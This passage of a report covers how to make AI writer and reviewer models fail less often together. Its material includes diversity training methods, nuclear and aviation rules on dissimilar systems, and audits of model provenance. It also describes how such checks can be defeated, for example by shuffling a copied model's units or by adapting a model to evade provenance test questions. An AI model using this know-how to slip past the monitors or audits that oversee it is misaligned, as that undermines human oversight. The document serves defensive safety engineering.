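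Two good models are nearly always right on familiar data, so they have little room to differ there. Two methods from 2022 therefore encourage disagreement on new, unlabelled inputs. Suppose every cow in the training pictures stands on grass, so a model could learn to recognise either the animal or the grass. D-BAT, by Pagliardini and colleagues, trains models one after another. Each new model must correctly label the training pictures but disagree with earlier models on new pictures, such as cows on a beach, so one model has to rely on the animal and another on the background. DivDis, by Lee, Yao and Finn, trains several sets of predictions within one network and makes them as statistically independent as possible on the new pictures. A few labelled examples then show which set to keep.

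Requiring two models to disagree is more useful for finding one good model than for building a reliable reviewer. On a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them will be wrong, so they never fail together. But every such question raises an alarm, and the user has to find out which model was right.

Training for disagreement has not yet helped language models much. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) tested groups of language models on text unlike their training data. Negative correlation learning gave no significant improvement over groups that differed only by chance, with any of the several measures of difference he tried. Penalising models for having similar internal representations of the same examples helped image classifiers, but he found no version that helped language models. Yunis measured how well the groups predicted text, so the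 models' factual errors may still have overlapped less.

### Writing the same requirement in two languages

A developer can also keep the same model and change the form of the task. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* on formal specifications, which state in logic what a program must do. They had a model write each specification in two languages and accepted it only if an automated logic solver proved that the two versions meant the same thing.

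Many of the tasks were simple to describe. In one, the correct output was the largest position in a list at which a number is smaller than the number before it, or −1 if there is no such position. Qwen3.6-Flash wrote 30 specifications for this task, and only five were correct. Eight made the same mistake of allowing −1 even when such a position existed, so the most common answer was wrong.

To make this kind of mistake less likely to recur, the researchers' program cut ten initial attempts into fragments and used these as the vocabulary of two new languages. It chose the fragments so that each attempt had a different structure in each language, so the model couldn't reuse the structure of its first version when writing the second. On the list problem, the matching pairs were now correct.

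Across two sets of programming problems, the researchers counted how many pairs of wrong specifications had the same meaning.

| | Both in one ordinary language | One in each of the two new languages |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (simpler problems) | 25.23% | 21.88% |
| LiveCodeBench (contest problems) | 10.07% | 5.72% |

On average across GPT-5.4 mini and two settings of Qwen3.6-Flash, matching errors fell by about an eighth on the simpler problems and by over two-fifths on the contest problems. These figures cover only pairs in which both versions were wrong, so they don't show whether the two versions failed together less often.

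The two-language method used 1.4 times as many tokens (pieces of text) as choosing the most common specification. On HumanEval+, it accepted a specification for 30% of tasks, compared with 73% for the most common choice. Much of that difference was a benefit, because the initial attempts included a correct specification for only 39% of tasks. Multiplying the average acceptance and accuracy rates suggests that the two-language method accepted a specification that failed the researchers' tests on roughly 13% of tasks, compared with roughly 46% for the most common choice.

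When the researchers built each language from a random half of the initial attempts, the share of accepted specifications that were correct fell by a relative 15%. As with random halves of a data collection, using disjoint sets was not enough, and the differences had to be deliberate. The full method still had a common cause of failure because both languages drew on the same initial attempts. Wrong specifications that both languages agreed on made up 39% of its 216 failures, and in most of these cases none of the initial attempts had been correct.

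In earlier experiments, changing only the programming language reduced joint failures only slightly. Dai and colleagues may have achieved a larger reduction because they designed their languages to prevent the model from copying its own structure. Disagreement between the languages also revealed an ambiguity in one task, which asked whether a word or any of its rotations appears inside another word but didn't cover the case of an empty word. Most specifications in one language required the answer "true" for that case, while most in the other required "false". A user could then say which answer was intended.

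### Checkers that are not language models

The solver in that experiment is more thoroughly separated, and so is a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. Neither learns from web text or human ratings, so neither can pick up a misconception from the same training data as the model it checks. A proof checker may contain bugs, but engineers can keep its essential part small enough to inspect closely.

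The remaining risk is in the specification, which states what the checker has to prove. Suppose a program for the list problem stops searching too early and returns −1 for the list 6, 0, 1, 2, 3, when the correct answer is 1. Even a perfect checker would accept this program under the specification that wrongly allows −1. Specifications with gaps like this are common. Dai and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-5 wrote contracts, or conditions on a program's behaviour, for simple Python problems. Among the contracts that raised no false alarms, only 39.5% caught every planted bug.

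If one model writes both the program and the specification, a single misreading can affect both. A person can reduce that risk by reading the specification, which may be much shorter than the program. The method also needs a task that someone can state in logic, so a checker can verify that a program sorts correctly but not that a report is fair. Some questions are still too hard for the solver. In Dai and colleagues' experiment, nearly 18% of the failures involved comparisons that it could not settle, mostly because it ran out of time.

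### Cost and strength of evidence

The last column of this table shows how strong the evidence is that each choice reduces shared errors between language models, so results from image classifiers count for less.

| Separation | Main cost | Common causes it can remove | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random halves of one data source | Each model learns from less data | Errors found on very few pages | Weak; combining image classifiers trained this way gave no gain |
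| Data of different kinds | Collecting a second body of text, and often lower accuracy | Errors peculiar to one source, period or language | Moderate for images, weak for language models |
| A model from another company | A second supplier's fees | Habits, instructions and private tools of one team | Moderate for a small effect; *FinGREAT* shows none |
| A second team in one company | Duplicate staff and raters | The same, unless the teams share requirements or staff | Weak; inferred from the small company effect |
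| A different architecture | Training a second model from the beginning | Errors that come from one design | Weak; Michaelov and colleagues found very similar word predictions |
| New random seeds | Repeating fine-tuning, or pretraining for a larger effect | Accidents of one training run | Moderate; groups of reward models improved but kept some shared flaws |
| Training for disagreement | Training models together or in sequence, and more false alarms | Reliance on the same misleading clue | Weak; Yunis found no significant gain for language models |
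| Choosing models that write differently | A few thousand sample answers per model | No particular cause; it avoids the most similar pairs | Moderate; about a tenth fewer wrong majority votes |
| Two specification languages | 1.4 times as many tokens, and fewer accepted answers | Errors tied to one way of writing a requirement | Moderate; Dai and colleagues found fewer matching errors in a controlled test |
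| A solver or proof checker | Writing and reviewing a formal specification | Learned errors in the checking step | Strong for that step, but errors in the specification remain |

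## How nuclear and aviation regulators decide that two systems are different enough

After choosing how to separate two models, a developer still has to convince someone else that they are different enough. Nuclear and aviation regulators have made that judgement about other safety systems for decades, without measuring how often two systems fail together. Nuclear regulators assume that identical systems will fail together and check what would happen next. Aviation regulators let a manufacturer do somewhat less development work on two systems if it shows that they are dissimilar.

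### Assuming a joint failure

A reactor's protection system shuts the reactor down and starts emergency cooling when its sensors detect a problem. It typically has four identical channels, so that a broken part in one does no harm. But a software fault can disable all four at once because they run the same program. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) holds that traditional design analysis can't predict how likely this is, so it requires applicants to assume that such a failure has happened.

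The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) explains how the regulator's staff should review the resulting analysis. In outline, the applicant has to:

1. Rank the system by its importance to safety. A system that shuts down the reactor needs the most rigorous analysis, and a chiller for the control room needs a lighter one.
2. Suppose that a design fault disables every copy of the same component or program at once.
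3. Rule the fault out if possible, for example by showing that different parts of the system can each do the job and have no components or maintenance tools in common.
4. Otherwise, repeat the analysis of each accident in the plant's safety report with the affected equipment disabled.
5. Where the outcome is unacceptable, provide a "diverse means" of protection, such as a second automatic system or a manual control that operators have time to use.
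6. Give operators separate displays and controls for the most important safety functions.

An applicant can also rule out a fault by testing, but the tests must cover every possible combination and sequence of inputs, so this method works only for very simple devices.

The method behind these steps goes back to a 1979 study of one Westinghouse protection system. *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* (Preckshot, 1994) rewrote it as general guidance. The applicant divides a protection system into "blocks", the smallest parts whose internal failures will not spread to other parts. The applicant then assumes that all identical blocks fail together and produce the most harmful credible outputs. Even with these failures, the radiation dose must stay within a tenth of the regulatory limit for events that operators should expect during a plant's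 life. For rarer accidents, the dose may reach the full limit, as long as the containment holds.

This procedure assumes the worst possible error correlation between the four channels, so the regulator doesn't have to estimate it. But an applicant who proposes a backup still has to document why the backup is unlikely to fail from the same cause, and NRC staff have to decide whether they believe the explanation.

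### The risk-informed option and the industry's objections

The NRC's 1993 policy required an applicant to provide a diverse backup whenever a hypothetical software fault could disable a safety function. Its *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems*, which the commissioners approved in May 2023, lets an applicant omit the backup by showing that the fault would not contribute significantly to the plant's risk. The industry's research institute, EPRI, had already applied risk-informed methods in its *Guideline for Performing Defense-in-Depth and Diversity Assessments for Digital Upgrades* (2004).

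The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, was the only organisation to comment on the draft of the 2024 guidance. According to the NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Standard Review Plan*, NEI wanted the guidance to cover only major safety systems, such as those for shutdown and emergency cooling. The NRC staff refused because the commissioners' policy covers digital control systems in general, and a change to a minor system may still need the regulator's approval.

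The draft also called for independent confirmation that an applicant's hazard analysis was "correct and complete" if the applicant wanted to use something other than diversity or testing. NEI objected that even ordinary accident analysis covers only the most credible and most serious events. The staff answered that nobody can make sure a design is free of common faults, so an applicant who reduces diversity has to offer other grounds for confidence. But they dropped the independent confirmation from the final version, which requires an analysis that is "sufficiently correct and complete".

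The most important disagreement was over how probable applicants should assume the software fault to be. NEI complained that the guidance pushes them towards treating it as certain or nearly certain, which could distort the estimate of risk when combined with similarly cautious assumptions about fires. The staff replied that there is not yet enough experience to estimate the probability of such faults reliably. NEI is right that combining pessimistic assumptions can exaggerate a risk, but justifying a lower probability would take evidence, and protection systems face too few real emergencies to provide much. AI developers can gather such evidence more easily, by giving two models thousands of tasks and counting how many both fail.

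A presidential order of May 2025 gave the NRC 18 months to overhaul its regulations and guidance, so anyone applying these rules should check for a later version.

### What counts as a difference

Preckshot sorts differences between systems into six attributes and ranks the differences within each by their effect. These are the top and bottom of each ranking:

| Attribute | Most effective difference | Least effective difference |
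|---|---|---|
| Design | Different technologies, such as analogue and digital | Different arrangements of components |
| Equipment | Different manufacturers with fundamentally different designs | Different versions of one design |
| Function | Different physical mechanisms, such as inserting control rods and injecting boron | Different response times |
| People | Different companies | Different testers or installers |
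| Signal | Different quantities that sensors detect through different physical effects | A second set of similar sensors for the same quantity |
| Software | Different algorithms and logic | Different programming languages |

The low rank of programming languages is consistent with the experiments described earlier, in which changing the language did little to prevent joint failures. Preckshot reasons that modern languages offer much the same features, so switching languages hardly changes a program's logic. He cites Knight and Leveson's experiment as a warning that different programmers too often make similar mistakes.

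Systems that look different on paper may also share components. Two suppliers may buy circuit boards from one manufacturer and sell them under their own labels. Two separately written safety programs may run on the same operating system, and a fault there can stop both. Hiring an inexperienced company may guarantee diversity but introduce basic errors that an experienced one would have avoided.

Preckshot treats an analogue system as a clear alternative to a digital one, but two digital systems need further differences. If different manufacturers built them from different computer equipment, they should also differ in software, or in both function and signals. If one developer built both from similar equipment, they need different software and a difference in either function or signals. These are rules of thumb, and the applicant still has to argue that a particular combination is sufficient.

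### Scoring diversity

Such arguments were hard to settle. By 2010, acceptance generally depended on "the experience and engineering judgment of the NRC staff", and companies found it difficult to predict what would pass. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory therefore tried to establish how much diversity is enough in the NRC's *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems*. They studied designs from nuclear plants, railways, chemical works, aircraft and spacecraft, and derived three acceptable strategies:

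- Strategy A uses fundamentally different technologies, such as an analogue system and a digital one.
- Strategy B uses different approaches within one technology, such as a microprocessor and a programmable logic chip.
- Strategy C uses different architectures within one approach, such as two families of microprocessor.

The more similar the technologies are, the more differences the designer has to add. The basic version of Strategy A includes seven deliberate differences, Strategy B nine and Strategy C twelve. All three include different design companies and different sensor signals.

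The researchers also built a scoring tool. It splits Preckshot's equipment attribute into manufacturer and processing hardware, which gives seven attributes with 25 possible differences between them. Each difference has a weight that reflects Preckshot's ranking. With three differences in an attribute, the weights are 0.5, 0.333 and 0.167, and with four they are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Each attribute has a weight of its own, and the score is:

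score = 100 × the sum, over all attributes, of (attribute weight × total weight of the differences present)

Dividing the score by 271 gives a normalised score, and the researchers recommend 1.0 as the pass mark.

In the worked example, conditions at a plant might exceed safety limits if its protection software failed during a large pipe break. The owner first scores the existing digital system, then designs an analogue backup from another manufacturer and scores that.

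| Attribute | Attribute weight | Points for the existing system | Points with the analogue backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1.000 | 0 | 66.7 |
| Manufacturer | 0.250 | 0 | 10.0 |
| Processing hardware | 0.644 | 0 | 45.1 |
| Function | 0.600 | 50.0 | 60.0 |
| People | 0.683 | 0 | 47.8 |
| Signal | 0.867 | 72.2 | 43.4 |
| Software or logic | 0.733 | 29.3 | 73.3 |
| Total | | 152 | 346 |
| Normalised score | | 0.56 | 1.28 |

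The existing system scores 72.2 points for signals because it has the two most effective differences in that attribute. Their weights add up to 0.833, and 0.833 × 0.867 × 100 = 72.2.

The owner made only five deliberate choices for the backup. The tool automatically credits another twelve differences, on the grounds that an analogue system from another company will also have different designers, logic and so on. These automatic credits supply 193 of the 346 points. The researchers tell users to remove any that don't apply, but a careless user could pass a design largely on differences nobody has checked.

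The attribute weights record how often engineers had used each kind of difference in 15 earlier designs and official recommendations. None of these numbers is based on counts of joint failures. Signal differences appeared 39 times out of a possible 45, which gives a weight of 0.867, while manufacturer differences appeared 15 times out of 60. The researchers assume that common precautions are effective, although engineers may also favour a precaution because it is cheap. They left out designs that did not rely on diversity, so the weights can't show whether those designs fared any worse.

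The pass mark has the same weakness, because it is the average score of the 15 examples. The researchers checked it against a backup system typical of those the NRC had approved, which scored 1.07. This shows that the tool is consistent with an earlier decision by the regulator, but it doesn't show that the decision was right. The document also gives the average as 259, 271 and 286 in different places, so a design with 275 points would pass on two of those figures and fail on the third.

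The tool also treats the attributes as largely independent choices, but Preckshot warns that they are closely connected. The NRC now tells its staff that the method "has not been benchmarked" and should not be the sole basis for accepting a design. It is still useful as a checklist because applicants who use it must state exactly which differences they are relying on.

### Two nuclear power stations

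Sizewell B in England, which began commercial operation in 1995, is the main example of Strategy A. Westinghouse built the plant's primary protection system around Intel microprocessors. British regulators worried that a single software fault could disable it, so they required a backup based on thoroughly different technology. British Energy and GEC built one from Laddic devices, which perform logic by sending pulses of current through magnetic cores and had long been used in older British reactors. The two systems exchange no data, and their sensors come from different vendors.

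The backup covers only events that are likely to occur more than once in a thousand years. Suppose, for illustration, that the primary system fails on one demand in 10,000. Without a backup, the plant would be unprotected once in 100,000 years against an event that happens every ten years, and once in 100 million years against an event that happens every 10,000 years. Most of the backup's benefit therefore comes from covering frequent events, and leaving out the rest keeps it simple.

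The Darlington nuclear plant in Canada, whose first units entered service in 1990, has two computerised shutdown systems. One drops solid rods into the reactor and the other injects a liquid that absorbs neutrons. Either can stop the reactor in under two seconds. The systems use different computers, programming languages and development teams, although both teams worked for the same company. Applying the weights above to the differences the NRC lists for Darlington gives about 299 points, or a normalised score of 1.10.

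That score includes full marks for signals. Yet most of the variety in what Darlington measures is within each shutdown system, and the two systems rely on different quantities from each other in only a few cases. The different mechanisms protect against a jammed rod or a blocked valve, but not against both programs misreading the same event, because then neither mechanism would start. The total score doesn't show which shared failure each difference would prevent, so an assessor has to work that out separately.

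### Airliners

Flight-critical electronics must fail less than once in a billion hours. DO-178C, the standard that aviation authorities accept for aircraft software, describes dissimilar programs as one way to avoid some shared errors. It adds that the protection they give can't usually be measured. Manufacturers therefore generally use them as an extra safeguard once the software has met the normal verification requirements.

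ARP4754B, the corresponding standard for whole aircraft systems, is more definite about what a manufacturer gains by showing independence. Engineers assign each function a development assurance level, from A for functions whose failure could be catastrophic to E for those whose failure has no effect on safety. Suppose a catastrophe would occur only if two functions both failed. If the manufacturer can show that the functions are independent, it may develop one to level A and the other to level C, or both to level B. To do so, it has to give them different requirements, so that one misunderstanding can't affect both, and develop their equipment and software differently. If it can't show independence, it has to use level A for both.

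A manufacturer that uses dissimilar programs therefore gets a limited reduction in development work, but it can never assign each program a failure rate and multiply the two rates. The NRC reports that an earlier edition of the standard also tied the amount of credit to the kinds of design error that the dissimilarity was shown to cover.

The Airbus A320, certified in 1988, has two dissimilar flight-control systems. The primary and secondary systems come from different suppliers, and one uses Motorola processors while the other uses Intel processors. Each system pairs a control computer with a monitor computer, and separate teams programmed the two. The monitor calculates its own commands and compares them with the control computer's. If they disagree, a spare unit or the other system takes over. The secondary system also has its own specification and simpler control laws, so an error in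 the primary system's specification need not affect it.

Boeing chose differently for the 777, certified in 1995. The plane has three identical flight computers, each with three "lanes" that do the same calculations on different processors, made by Motorola, Intel and AMD. All nine lanes use the same source code, which three different compilers translate into instructions for the processors. A fault in one make of processor or one compiler should therefore affect only one lane in each computer, but a mistake in the source code would reach all nine.

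Boeing had originally planned separately written programs. According to the NRC, it dropped the idea for three reasons:

- Managing several teams would be burdensome and prone to error.
- Keeping the teams apart would restrict their contact with the system engineers, and errors in the requirements might go uncorrected.
- Separate programming would not prevent common programming mistakes.

The theory and experiments in earlier sections support much of this, although in Knight and Leveson's data three voting programs still failed far less often than one. Boeing's decision makes most sense if the effort it saved went into improving the single program, and the company did apply formal analysis to the flight-control algorithms. Its design goals also required that no single hardware fault, however improbable, disable more than one of the three computers, and using different processors directly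 serves that goal.

On the nuclear scale, the A320's differences would score about 0.61, and the 777's would score at most 0.51, even with full marks for its sensors. Both aircraft passed the aviation test but would fail the nuclear one. Aircraft were left out when the scale's weights were set because limits on size and weight restrict aircraft designers' choices.

The International Space Station provides a rare real example of diversity helping when computers failed together. In April 2001, a few days after new software was installed, all three of the station's main control computers failed. Computers at the next level down, which had different software and different jobs, kept basic functions such as life support running and sent the failed computers a command to restart. One of the three later started working again.

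### Applying the attributes to AI models

Each nuclear attribute has some equivalent for a pair of AI models, but most of the equivalents are weaker.

| Attribute | Nearest equivalent for AI models | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Design | A language model and a proof checker | Two language models are closer to two families of microprocessor than to analogue and digital |
| Manufacturer | Models from rival developers | Both may have the same starting weights or data supplier |
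| Processing hardware | Different chips and software for running the models | A model keeps its learned errors on any chip |
| Function | A safeguard with a different job, such as a program that blocks large payments | A reviewer that reads code and gives an opinion needs much the same understanding as the writer |
| People | Separate staff, raters and testers | Published methods and outside suppliers connect the teams |
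| Signal | Separate evidence, such as the bug report for the writer and payment records for the reviewer | If both rely on the same mistaken bug report, both can misunderstand the task |
| Software or logic | Models that solve a problem by different methods | Training determines the method, so no engineer chose it and nobody can confirm it by reading the code |

The Google and Writer models from the previous section are much like Preckshot's relabelled circuit boards. They had different company names, but their shared errors were almost identical.

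The 25 differences in the scoring tool do not include training data, which is among the most plausible common causes of failure in AI models. Suppose a writer model and a reviewer model come from rival companies, have different architectures and run on different chips. The pair would score about 0.70 if given full marks for different logic. Giving the reviewer completely separate sources of information would raise the score to about 1.02, just above the pass mark. Neither score would change if both developers had trained on exactly the same text. An assessor could add training data as an eighth attribute, but would have no basis for choosing its weight, because the evidence on how much different data helps language models is weak.

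The aviation standards suit trained models no better. Under DO-178C, engineers are expected to trace code back to the requirement it fulfils, and nobody can do that for the billions of parameters in a trained model. The existing rules also give assessors no method for judging how dissimilar two trained models are. In 2019, the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE set up a joint effort to write separate guidance for machine learning in aviation.

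Preckshot counts two pieces of software as separate blocks only if a fault in one can't make the other fail. He recommends one-way communication and a check on the format and value of all incoming data. A reviewer model has to read the writer model's draft, and no format check can detect a persuasive but mistaken explanation. On a strict reading, the writer and reviewer are a single block, and the assessor should assume they fail together. The A320's monitor avoids this problem by computing its own answer first. A second model could do the same by solving the task before it sees the first model's solution, though this would take more computation than reading a draft.

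Nuclear engineers can work from a fixed list of accidents, and they know that shutting down is usually the safe response. No such list exists for a general-purpose AI agent, but a company could write one for a narrow use and follow the nuclear procedure without knowing how its models were trained.

In the payment software example from earlier sections, the company supposes that the writer has produced a fix that charges some customers twice and that the reviewer has approved it. The company may be able to tolerate that failure if a nightly comparison with bank records would find and refund the duplicates. It then supposes that an approved fix sends card numbers to an outside server. No later check can recall them, so the company needs a diverse means of protection that would work even if the two models made exactly the same mistakes, such as a conventional program that blocks card numbers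 from leaving the network.

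## Documenting and auditing where a model came from

Anyone deciding whether two models are different enough needs to know that the claimed differences are real. Nobody can read a language model's history from its weights, so an auditor starts with its provenance, which is the documented record of its data, starting weights, suppliers, training steps and developers. Auditors can now check some of these records against the model itself, but the checks are much better at finding a shared origin than at ruling one out.

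### The records and what each can establish

The auditor needs the same records from both developers, because the point is to compare them.

| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Data sources | Which documents both models learned from | Different documents that repeat the same error |
| Filters | Whether both developers removed the same kinds of text | What the missing text would have taught |
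| Starting weights | Whether one model descends from the other, or both from a third | Everything that later training added |
| Suppliers and subcontractors | Whether the same firms wrote examples, grading criteria or training environments | Whether they delivered the same material to both |
| Outputs of other models used in training | Whether one model learned from the other, or both from a third | Which errors it picked up |
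| Staff and code | Whether the same people or programs shaped both models | What people remember from earlier jobs |

Two competitors will not want to show each other their training data. Each can instead give the auditor a hash of every document, a short code computed from its text. The auditor counts the matching hashes without reading either collection. Changing a single character changes the hash completely, so this finds only exact copies. To catch near-copies, the developers would also have to hand over the MinHash signatures described earlier.

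Training data generated by other models is the hardest to document. A developer knows when it has deliberately trained on a rival's answers, but may not know how much chatbot text its web crawl collected.

### What developers have to publish

Two laws already require developers to publish information about their training data. The European Union's AI Act requires the provider of any general-purpose model to publish a summary, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets.

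| Record | EU summary | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Data sources | Large public datasets by name, and the top 10% of scraped web domains | Sources or owners of the datasets |
| Filters | Steps taken to respect copyright opt-outs and remove illegal content | Whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why |
| Starting weights | The base model, if the new one is a modification of a model already on the market | Not required |
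| Suppliers | Private datasets by name only if they are publicly known | Whether the developer bought or licensed data |
| Outputs of other models | Names of the models used, if they are on the market | Whether the developer used synthetic data |
| Staff and code | Not required | Not required |

The European summary is the more useful of the two for comparing models, but an auditor could use it only to find common sources, not to rule them out. If two developers each scraped a million domains, each would list 100,000 and omit 900,000. California's wording allows descriptions as broad as "publicly available web data", which would fit almost every large model. Lawmakers wrote both rules mainly with copyright and consumers in mind, which probably explains why they omit much of what matters for shared errors, such as who wrote the grading criteria.

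Voluntary disclosure adds little. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) scores developers on 100 indicators of openness. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) reported that the average score had fallen from 58 to 40 in a year and that training data was one of the subjects on which companies disclosed least. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, because the team made several indicators stricter and added companies such as DeepSeek and xAI for the first time (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

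Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) explains that seven of the 13 companies submitted their own transparency reports and that the index team had to prepare the other six, including Anthropic's. Companies earn points for disclosing information, so even a perfect score wouldn't mean that an outsider had checked the answers against the company's files.

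### Testing for shared starting weights

An auditor who has both models' weights can test one of these records precisely. Training changes a model's random starting weights but leaves traces of them. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses those traces to test whether two models started from separate random weights.

Their test relies on a symmetry. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, which are small calculations whose results the layer combines. Swapping two units along with their connections does not change the model's outputs. Random starting weights make every order of the units equally likely, and standard training methods treat all positions alike, so every order remains equally likely after training.

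To compare model A with model B, the auditor takes these steps:

1. Measure how similar A's weights are to B's, position by position.
2. Shuffle A's hidden units at random. The result is a copy that works identically and that A's training could just as easily have produced.
3. Measure how similar the copy is to B, and repeat this for T different copies.
4. Count how many copies are at least as similar to B as the real A is.

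If the two models started separately, the real A has no reason to resemble B more than its shuffled copies do, so it is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. If B descends from A, the fifth unit in A still resembles the fifth unit in B, and shuffling destroys the resemblance. The p-value is the probability of so high a ranking when the models started separately:

p = (1 + number of copies at least as similar to B) / (T + 1)

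If there are 99 copies and a model beats them all, its p-value is 0.01. The p-value is exact whatever data the developers used, and A's developer doesn't have to trust anything B's developer says.

Getting a much smaller p-value this way would take a huge number of copies, so Zhu and colleagues also use a shortcut. They pair each unit in A with a similar unit in B and check whether the paired units occupy the same positions. For unrelated models, the pairing is a random shuffle, which would match every position in a ten-unit layer only once in 3,628,800 tries. Real layers have thousands of units, so a full match by chance is far less likely.

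Zhu and colleagues tried the tests on 21 public models that share the architecture of Meta's Llama 7B, which gives 210 pairs. Public documentation showed that 69 were related, and the tests identified all of them. The shortcut gave each related pair a p-value below 1 in 10³⁰⁷. One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount originally used to train Llama 2. The researchers also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the company Mistral, derives from Llama 2.

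Comparing the models' outputs would have been misleading about their ancestry. CodeLlama, which Meta built from Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2 in its word predictions than two separately trained models did from each other. Common ancestry is therefore a poor guide to how similarly two models will behave.

A dishonest developer can defeat the first test by copying a model and then shuffling its hidden units, which takes almost no effort. Zhu and colleagues' second test addresses this. In many current models, each hidden unit multiplies two numbers, each computed from a separate set of weights. Anyone who shuffles the units has to shuffle both sets in the same way, or the model stops working properly. The auditor therefore pairs A's units with B's twice, once using each set, and checks whether the two pairings agree. If one model comes from the other, the pairings agree no matter how the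 developer shuffled the units.

Nobody has proved that the second test gives exact p-values, but its results for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as exact p-values would be. Its results for related pairs were practically zero. The test still detected the relationship after the researchers retrained individual layers of a related model from scratch. It also works on models with different architectures, and it identified the layers of Llama 3.1-8B that Meta had probably reused in the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. It can't tell whether one model was derived from the other or both were derived from a third.

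Both tests could help explain the nearly identical errors of the Google and Writer models, but only if both companies let an auditor examine their weights.

"Independence" in the paper's title has a much narrower meaning than independence of errors. Zhu and colleagues treat only the starting weights as random, so two models with separate starting weights count as independent even if they trained on exactly the same text or one learned from the other's outputs. To check for false alarms, the researchers trained two models with the same architecture and training data but different starting weights and data order. The lowest of 16 p-values from four stages of training was 0.027, which chance could easily produce, so the tests gave no false alarm under this definition. In Eckhardt and Lee's theory, however, two such models have the same hard inputs.

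### Proving which data a model trained on

To check the data records, an auditor has to connect a list of files to a finished set of weights. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose that developers hand over a training transcript. It contains the data in the order of use, the code, and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. The auditor can then make three checks:

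- **Seed.** The developer computes a hash of the whole dataset and uses it to set both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing anything in the dataset changes both. The developer therefore can't finish training and then search for a more respectable dataset that would lead to the same weights.
- **Memorisation.** A model does unusually well on text that it has just seen. The auditor takes a small sample from each segment of the data and checks that the model's performance on it jumps at the right checkpoint.
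- **Retraining.** The auditor repeats the training between two checkpoints and compares the result with the weights that the developer reported.

The first two checks use about 1.3% as much computing as the original training when run on a 1% sample of the data. In experiments with a small GPT-2 model, Choi and colleagues could detect transcripts that spliced two training runs together, contained made-up checkpoints or listed data the model had never seen.

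Undeclared data is harder to detect, and it matters most when an auditor is checking whether two models share a source. The auditor can't run the memorisation check on text they don't have. Retraining exposes the extra data only if the auditor picks a segment that contains some. A large addition to one segment causes a suspicious jump in the weights, so the auditor can see which segment to retrain. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest addition to a few segments would escape detection.

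Suppose a training run has 1,000 segments and the developer hid undeclared data in ten of them. An auditor who retrains 20 segments at random has an 18% chance of picking at least one of the ten. To raise that chance to 95%, the auditor would have to retrain about 260 segments, more than a quarter of the run.

The method doesn't cover reinforcement learning either, because the data depends on what the model does during training, so the developer can't fix it in advance. It therefore doesn't cover purchased training environments, one of the common causes listed earlier. The auditor also needs access to the developer's data, weights and code, and to hardware that can repeat part of the training.

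Cryptographers are working on audits that don't require full access. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. Proving an entire training run takes far too much computation for large models, so researchers prove something smaller. For example, *ZKPROV* (2025) ties a model to a claimed dataset without proving every step of the training. It is aimed at fields such as healthcare, where the data has to stay private.

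*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves the training out of the proof. The developer first commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves how the model performs on them. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the operations that the method covers took 131 seconds, and checking the proof took less than half a second. Because the proof doesn't depend on how the model reached its final state, the computation required doesn't grow with the length of the training, but the proof also provides no evidence about the model's origin.

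*Training Witnesses* (2026) comes closer to what a provenance auditor needs. In its scheme, the developer keeps a record of the training run that it can add to but not delete from, and anyone checking the record can ask whether the model trained on a given document. The scheme protects against a developer falsely claiming to have left a document out only when the data and the training procedure are open, and frontier developers keep both secret.

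Another option is secure hardware, where a processor with a built-in secret key signs a statement of which program and files it loaded, and the auditor checks the signature. This avoids the enormous calculations of a zero-knowledge proof, but the auditor has to trust the chip's maker. The signature also covers only work done on that chip. A developer could generate training examples with a rival's model on another computer, and the secure processor would sign only that it had loaded the files. Cryptographic proofs have the same gap, since a hash of a file doesn't show who or what wrote it.

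Research on proving which model answers a question has progressed further. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that a given response came from it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times, which is too much for everyday use but might be acceptable for spot checks. A buyer could use such proofs to confirm that the reviewer in use is the version that was audited.

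### Testing a model from the outside

Often an auditor can only send a model questions and read its replies. Several tests of a model's origin work with this limited access, at least to the suspect model. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes one that samples the outputs of two models to determine whether the second is a customised version of the first.

Another test uses the order in which a model saw its training examples. Later examples leave stronger traces than earlier ones, so if a suspect model's behaviour correlates with the order of another developer's training data, it probably derives from that developer's model. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) applies this test to whole models and to samples of their text. The original developer doesn't have to plant anything in advance, but must supply the ordered list of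 its training examples.

These tests detect whether models share ancestry, but not whether they were trained in similar ways. *Stemma* (2026), a more recent method, explicitly counts two models as unrelated if neither derives from the other and they have no common parent, even if their architecture or training is similar. It also assumes that nobody has adapted the suspect model to recognise and evade the test questions. An auditor can't safely assume this if they suspect a supplier of passing off one company's model as another's.

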